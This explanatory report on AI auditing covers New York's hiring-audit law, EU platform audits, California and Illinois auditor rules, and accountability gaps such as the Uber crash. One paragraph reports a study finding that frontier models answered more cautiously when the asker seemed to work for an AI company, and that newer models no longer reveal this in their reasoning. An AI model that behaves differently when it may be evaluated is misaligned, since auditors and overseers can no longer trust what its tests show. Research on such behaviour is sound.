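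Access determines how much of this the auditor can do. Some auditors see only a system's outputs, while others can examine the model, its data and the company's internal tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to people. He told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

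The auditor also needs a standard to measure the system against, but AI auditors have few agreed ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes their field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Unless a law prescribes a test, the auditor and the client may choose one, and the client has an interest in an easy test. Bogen (2025), of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights organisation, advises auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Readers can then at least judge how hard the test was.

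Finally, the auditor delivers a report. The client may publish all of it, a summary or nothing, depending on the law and the contract. An audit improves a system only if the client, a regulator or a court acts on that report.

### How a hiring audit compares groups

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless they make sure that it has had a bias audit and notify applicants, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year and compare how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of these.

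Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for jobs, and the tool puts 300 of the men and 216 of the women through to an interview. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects:

men: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30

women: 216 ÷ 800 = 0.27

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women, it is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. In the example, the ratio would fall below 0.8 if the tool selected fewer than 192 women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 could keep using the tool under this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Illinois has gone further and has prohibited the discriminatory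 use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The auditor has to leave out applicants who do not state their sex or race, which complicates the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much difference this could make. Suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 216 ÷ 1,000, or 0.216, and the impact ratio would be 0.72. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.39. The true ratio could therefore be on either side of the four-fifths line, even though the published figure is 0.90.

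Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and exactly half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 75 of them are men, it interviews 15 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

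The test also does not measure whether the tool picks suitable people. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless. Similarly, a good ratio at the bank would show that men and women were getting similar scores, but not that the system had read their payslips correctly.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of compliance. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything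 the search had missed.

The students found audit reports from 18 employers and applicant notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the sample had posted both. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. This could explain some of the missing notices, but employers had to post audit summaries publicly.

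Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published by early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

The audits they found were often hard to rely on because 83 percent lacked data on the sex or race of some applicants. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, but the researchers considered this worst case unrealistic. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28 percent, which is still high.

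Sixteen percent of the reports used test data in place of records of real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so that audit contained no information about the tool. Audits that used real records could also be misleading, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers. An employer could post an audit that included hardly any of its own applicants.

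Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of audits. The results differ partly because the first is a count of ratios and the second is a share of audits. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread over many audits. The later study also covered many more audits. Neither result describes hiring tools in general, because employers chose which audits the public could see.

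### How employers' discretion weakened the law

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer would need an audit if the AI score counted for 60 percent of its decision and an interview for 40 percent, but not if it swapped those weights and never used the score to overrule other conclusions.

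The employer makes this judgement itself, and applicants can't see how it weighs the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and they may have been right. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might use one outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", and because of it nobody can calculate from public information what share of employers is breaking the law.

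Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year-long violation, and a discrimination case could cost a large employer much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified an employer that had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8. The employer did not reply when they asked about the removal, and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

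The law may still have changed some employers' behavior. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Avoiding them could protect applicants from a biased tool, or it could mean that biased human recruiters assess them instead, and no law requires anyone to audit those recruiters.

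### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, which suits a law about visible problems such as overcharging. But applicants cannot complain about software ranking their CVs if they do not know it happened. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports two complaints in two years.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's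 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. The department's staff did not use their own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

No court has tested the 17 potential violations, but such a wide gap suggests that the department lacked the skills or the time to read the audits properly. When a law makes companies publish technical documents, the agency enforcing it needs officials who can understand them.

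The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints to the right staff, train those staff, and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because they would let officials test an employer's claim that its tool falls outside the law. The department may need employers' cooperation for this because, according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives it no power to investigate proactively.

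Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, predicts that the department will generally act more aggressively. The department has more money, more staff and a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was working on a broader strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers.

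### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies much less room to decide that they need no audit. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. These companies use AI to recommend posts and remove illegal ones, so an audit of their compliance is partly an audit of their AI systems.

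The platform hires and pays an independent auditor at least once a year. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year. The auditor's opinion on the platform's compliance can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

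A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it has not and what it will do instead. It must send the report to the authorities and publish it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version. The Commission can open its own investigation and impose fines.

The weak point of this design is the standard auditors have to apply. A New York auditor divides one selection rate by another, while a DSA auditor has to decide, for example, whether a platform has taken reasonable measures against risks to elections or to children. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same recommendation algorithm. As long as the platform chooses the auditor, it can pick a firm that is easily satisfied.

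### Comparing the two laws

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), CDT warns that an audit scheme can miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also demands independence, as well as openness about methods, findings and access. The table lists questions about the two laws based on these concerns.

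| Question | Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer, in practice | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| Which harms does the audit cover? | Unequal selection by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability | Breaches of the platform's duties under the DSA, including those on risks to society |
| How independent is the auditor? | The auditor may have no financial interest in the employer, but the employer pays for the audit | The law restricts fees and other work, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor |
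| What can the public see? | A summary on the employer's website | The report, without confidential parts |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law | The platform must act or explain itself, and the Commission may investigate |

The European law is better designed on nearly every point, and the last row of the table matters most. Bogen has argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In New York, publicity was meant to change employers' behavior. But students in the Cornell study clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit, often without success, so few applicants are likely to choose an employer by its impact ratios. According to CDT, New York's law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed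 what employers do.

One advantage of New York's approach is that employers must publish numbers, so Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate them and show where they were unreliable. An opinion such as "positive with comments" is much harder for an outsider to check. A better law would combine the DSA's coverage and follow-up with published figures in a standard format, kept in one public archive.

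### When the methods lag behind the models

Both laws rely on auditors knowing how to test the systems they audit. This is doubtful for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The problem also affects deployers, because the software company could build the bank's next scoring system on a frontier model.

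Auditing is difficult partly because a model may behave differently during a test. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

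Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both random samples and artificial test cases. A sample of real loan decisions would show how often the system errs now, while artificial loan files would show how it might handle a rare kind of fraud. The artificial files should look like ordinary applications, as the bank's planted errors do.

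Another proposal is to place auditors inside AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also embed outside evaluators in the leading companies.

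Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with the staff may come to share their views. Chiodo agrees, although he wants auditors to have more access to staff. The two aims are compatible if auditors interview staff freely but work elsewhere and report to someone else. The redactions would still be a problem, because readers would have to trust the company's account of why it removed a passage.

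There may also be too few auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and AI companies compete for the same specialists. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support the market for outside assessment with grants and competitions, so that there are enough assessors.

### What an audit can replace

The bank could hand an audit firm the checks it needs only occasionally. The firm could prepare the planted errors, decide the 600 randomly chosen files and compare scores between groups. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes developers using outside assessors in a similar way, to add expertise or capacity they lack. It sees this work as complementing a company's internal safety processes, not replacing them. Developers have an interest in that view because it leaves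 them in charge, but the bank's case supports it.

Suppose the bank approves 50 percent of men's applications all year. It approves 47.5 percent of women's for nine months, until a software update cuts the rate to 35 percent for the last three. If the same number of women apply each month, their approval rate for the whole year is about 44 percent. An annual audit that pooled the figures would report an impact ratio of 0.89, comfortably above four-fifths, although the current ratio is 0.70. A careful auditor would split the figures by month and find the drop, but nearly three months later than the bank's own analyst could have with a weekly check.

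The bank therefore still needs that analyst, as well as its reviewers and managers who can pause the system and act on the auditor's findings. If the audit firm took on any of those jobs, it would have to audit its own decisions the following year.

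## Who may audit: registration, independence and protection from liability

From 2029, California will forbid AI auditors to evaluate their own work. The ban is part of AB 1405, one of two laws on AI auditors that the state adopted on 9 September 2026. The other, SB 813, has the state identify auditors with proven expertise. An early draft of SB 813 also protected AI developers from some lawsuits if one of these auditors had certified their systems, but legislators removed that protection. In July, Illinois had already made yearly audits compulsory for the largest AI developers.

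### California's registry

The final text of the first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

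This definition leaves out some common kinds of audit. If the bank opened a branch in California, the definition would probably cover an audit of its safeguards against unlawful discrimination. It probably would not cover a test of how well the scores predict repayment, because that test would measure performance rather than legal compliance. An unregistered firm could keep selling such tests, and some clients might not distinguish them from covered audits.

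To register, auditors must list the California laws they audit under, their certifications and the standards they apply. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency publishes these details with a statement that California does not endorse the auditor. Each audit team must have the skills its work requires, but auditors do not have to pass an exam to register. Registration is therefore not proof of competence, though the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

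A registered auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, as well as possible remedies for each deficiency. It must also disclose any important gaps in the auditor's access. At the bank, an auditor who never saw the night shift's records would have to disclose that. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Without publication, outsiders could not recalculate the results, whereas researchers were able to do so for the hiring audits that employers published under New York's Local Law 144.

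The agency therefore depends on tips. It may investigate when somebody reports misconduct, and it can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. An auditor's employees are the most likely to know about a careless audit. AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the agency, the attorney general or the labor commissioner. An employee who thought the audit was sound but the client's AI system was dangerous would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

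### Which conflicts of interest the rules catch

Under AB 1405, auditors must turn down work if they have a financial, business or other tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. Auditors also may not assess anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client, so the bank's oversight contractor could not audit its own reviewers, and a consultancy that wrote the bank's procedure for stopping the system could not later audit that procedure.

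The law also restricts moves between clients and auditors. People who had material responsibility for a system at the client must wait 12 months before they can audit it. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but they may take one the day after they finish. An earlier draft of the law would have made them wait 12 months too. Without that wait, an auditor who hopes to work for the client has more reason to write a lenient report. But a long ban might lead specialists, who are already too few, to refuse to audit the companies they would most like to join.

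Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards, so they do not have to follow two sets of rules. Complaints against them go to the state's accountancy board, which specialises in accounts and may struggle to judge whether an accountant tested a credit model properly.

AB 1405 does not address the most basic conflict of interest. The client chooses the auditor and can switch to a more lenient firm after a harsh report. The state could reduce this pressure on auditors by assigning them itself or by requiring clients to keep the same auditor for a fixed term.

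### Auditors that the state singles out

SB 813 adds a second, more selective status, the "independent verification organization". Under the final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency gives this designation to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and to set procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

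Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, so designation, unlike registration, involves a judgement of competence. The agency must also consider how applicants manage conflicts of interest. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

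The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the technology, but they will help choose the criteria for the people who audit their employers. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to shape the rules in its favour, but does less to counter the companies' shared interest in audits that are cheap and easy to pass.

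The law gives companies little reason to hire a designated organisation. It does not require audits, and if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The 2025 drafts offered developers much more protection from liability.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. Its sponsor rewrote it in March to let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). Each organisation would write its own certification plan. The attorney general could reject an applicant with a poor plan but could not modify the plan.

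In the March draft, a certificate gave the defendant an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. An amendment of 1 May replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The court would start by assuming that a certified developer had been careful, and the injured person would have to produce evidence that it had not.

To see the difference, imagine an app that recommends insulin doses. Its developer obtains a certificate in January and carelessly skips a safety test in May. In June, while the certificate is still valid, a patient takes a harmful dose on the app's advice.

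| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate | What happens to the patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | It fails, even if the patient can prove that the developer carelessly skipped the test |
| May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | It can succeed if the patient finds evidence of carelessness, such as an internal email about the test |
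| Final law, September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | The court weighs the audit against the rest of the evidence |

The May version was much milder than the March one. People who sue for negligence in the US normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have mattered most early in a case, before the patient had obtained the developer's internal records. The presumption would not have helped the bank, because it protected only developers and covered only personal injury and property damage, which do not include a wrongly refused loan.

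The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee later that May. An amendment of 5 January 2026 removed the presumption, and the Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 three weeks later. This sequence suggests that the presumption was an obstacle but does not prove it, because an appropriations committee mainly considers costs and the January amendment made many other changes. One of them gave the attorney general's role to a new state commission, which later drafts also dropped.

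### Should a private certificate limit liability?

The 2025 drafts opened with three arguments for the shield: specialised private organisations could update their standards as quickly as the technology changed, lower litigation risk would encourage investment, and legal protection would give developers a reason to take more care. The last is the most persuasive, because few companies will pay for a demanding voluntary audit if they get nothing in return.

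Some invented figures show the appeal of a liability shield and the problem with it. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing harm that would cost it $50 million in court, an average of $1 million a year. A strict certifier charges $200,000 and demands fixes that cost $600,000 a year and halve the risk. A lenient certifier charges the same fee and demands no fixes. The table gives the developer's average yearly cost, including fees, fixes and court losses.

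| | No certificate | Lenient certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate gives no protection | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Certificate is a complete defence | $1.0 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

Without protection, the developer is better off with no certificate. With a complete defence, even the strict certifier saves it money, which is what supporters of a shield want. But the lenient certifier saves it far more, so the developer would choose it and the risk would stay at 2 percent. If the state allowed only strict certifiers, the risk would fall to 1 percent. Victims would then bear the remaining losses, an average of $500,000 a year.

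A liability shield can therefore make people safer only if the state can tell strict certifiers from lenient ones, which is hard while AI auditors have no settled standards. Supporters could reply that standards develop through use, and that the 2025 drafts let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm.

However, harm is a poor way to identify a lenient certifier. Suppose each certifier covers 200 systems like the developer's, and the chance of harm is 1 percent a year for each system under the strict certifier and 2 percent under the lenient one. The chance that at least one system causes harm in a given year is

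strict: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

lenient: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent

Both certifiers would probably give the attorney general grounds for revocation within a year. To tell them apart, the state would have to count incidents over several years or examine their work directly.

Another objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. The 2025 drafts covered AI applications of every kind, so demand could have grown much faster than the supply of specialists, and certifiers might have relied on trainees. Supporters can argue that reliable demand would attract more people to the profession, which is probably true over a decade, but developers would have been protected from liability as soon as the first certificates were issued.

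Critics also object that clients pay their examiners. The usual reply is that companies pay their financial auditors too, and investors still rely on audited accounts. But in the US, a public regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and a clean audit does not stop investors from suing a company for fraud. The comparison supports letting clients pay their examiners under supervision, but not protecting those clients from liability.

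The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a frontier AI developer's policy blueprint that includes liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", meaning no general protection for companies that meet set conditions. The institute argues that this liability would attach consequences to the blueprint's other obligations, but notes that the developer stated only the principle and left others to turn it into a workable standard.

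For now, the final wording of SB 813 is better than either shield. A careful developer can still show the court a thorough audit, and the patient can still point to the skipped test. But developers cannot predict how much an audit would help them, so many may not buy one.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois avoids this problem by requiring audits. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act draws on frontier AI laws in California and New York, neither of which requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

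The Illinois audit duty covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A developer cannot easily dispute its revenue, whereas an employer in New York could avoid an audit by giving an AI score less weight in its decisions. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028.

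Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6 percent of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share is much smaller. The fine alone may not deter them, but a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could drive customers away.

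Auditors check whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, as Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* explains. The framework, a public document, must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, among other subjects, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026). The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

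A developer that promises less can therefore pass an audit more easily. Suppose one company commits to testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and another commits to such tests "where appropriate". If both skip a test, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it has not. Readers therefore have to compare the frameworks as well as the audit results.

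Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). An auditor could compare these reports with the company's internal records to look for incidents it left out.

The first audits will be due a year before California's registry has to open. That registry appears to cover only audits under Californian law, so an auditor working only under the Illinois act probably would not need to register. A developer could still choose an organisation that California had designated under SB 813, if any exist by then. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the time before 2028 to decide how to combine their compliance work for the three states.

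### What the White House accord leaves open

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

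The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outside assessment, under which each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The clause does not define "independent" or set any qualifications.

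Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it was judging, or might agree to leave out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit if AI companies had to hire accredited assessors. Anyone can check her description of the gap against the clause, but her remedies need more scrutiny.

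Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Disclosure would be useful and take little effort. Accreditation is harder to judge, because it could exclude a small university team that is very good at finding dangerous behaviour but has never audited a company's controls. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She points to a new service that combines an examination of controls by accountants with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

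The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but they set no date for finishing the audits. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in a draft, but one that helped write the standards would later be checking its own work.

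### Government evaluators as an alternative

A government could avoid some of these conflicts by sending its own evaluators into AI companies. The evaluators' salaries would not depend on pleasing the company, and the company could not replace them after a harsh report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar by stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic has proposed would depend on the company's invitation, whereas the FRONTIER Act would legally require embedded evaluators. Government employees would be even more independent, although Lilian Edwards's warning about cultural capture applies to them too. Regular rotation and a ban on taking jobs at the company soon after leaving would reduce that risk.

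The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs. If each lab needed 20 evaluators, the government would have to hire 100 people. Companies competing for the same people can pay far more, but the government could probably fill that many posts.

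Government evaluation can also be secretive and depend on politics. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration told a few technology companies it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not know enough to volunteer. Private organisations designated under SB 813 will at least have to give the legislature summaries of their methods. Evaluators also need protection from ministers or officials who want a favoured company to pass.

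Congress has not settled on either approach. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, June 2026) has sections on both a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and independent verification, so a future law could combine public and private assessors.

That combination makes sense because the two jobs differ greatly in size. If 5,000 organisations like the bank each needed three auditors for a month, the work would take 1,250 people a year. A government that could supply inspectors for five labs would struggle to supply that many, so deployers will probably keep using private auditors, and they have the most to gain from a registry with strict rules. Inspectors at the company that built the underlying model would also not see whether the bank's night shift was reading the files.

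## How responsibility gets lost between the parties

An auditor may find that the bank's night shift skims its files, but that finding does not settle who must answer to an applicant the bank wrongly refused. The software company can blame the bank, the bank can blame its contractor, and the contractor can blame the bank's instructions. There is an accountability gap if none of the parties that could have prevented the harm has to answer for it.

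### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility, accountability and legal liability can apply to different parties, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. Accountability means that one party has to explain its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. Legal liability means that a court or an authority can punish a party or order it to pay compensation.

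A reviewer who accepts a score without opening the applicant's payslip is morally responsible for missing the error. The reviewer is accountable to a supervisor at the contractor, and the contractor is accountable to the bank. The bank may be liable to the applicant.

### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and developed it in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, when an automated system fails, a human operator who had limited control over it absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

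On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained and the car was little more than 20 metres away. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency if braking could make the crash less severe but not prevent it, so it relied on the safety driver to take over.

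The driver had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving interface, but her phone records showed she was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had removed the second operator from its test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the removal came less than five months before the crash, and that Uber's self-driving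 unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, a risk that Uber had not adequately recognised.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

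The driver was partly responsible, because she could have braked and she chose to watch a show. But Uber decided that one person would watch a car that usually drove itself, and that hardly anyone would check on that person. A more careful driver would have made one car safer that evening, while a second operator or working automatic brakes would have made the whole fleet safer. Criminal law deals poorly with failures like Uber's, because a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and a poor safety culture results from many people's decisions.

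The bank could make the same mistake by demanding that the contractor dismiss a reviewer who missed a misread payslip. If reviewers had only a minute per file, the replacement would soon miss one too.

Holding overseers to account can still be useful. Jauhiainen's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from earlier research that accountability makes people perform better and process information more thoroughly. This supports checking whether reviewers open each payslip, but not blaming them for errors that their workload or software kept them from noticing.

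### When the software leaves one option

An overseer's software can also affect how responsible the overseer feels. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the others from four, two or one.

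In the first nine videos, the AI system always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had understood less. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so a choice between two actions was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. The single-option group chose correctly more often and decided faster, because the AI system had in effect already decided. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of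 the AI system's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

Accuracy improved only in the group where the human had no real choice. Designers of review screens could add a second option to make overseers feel responsible again, but Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, which give people no real power to prevent harm.

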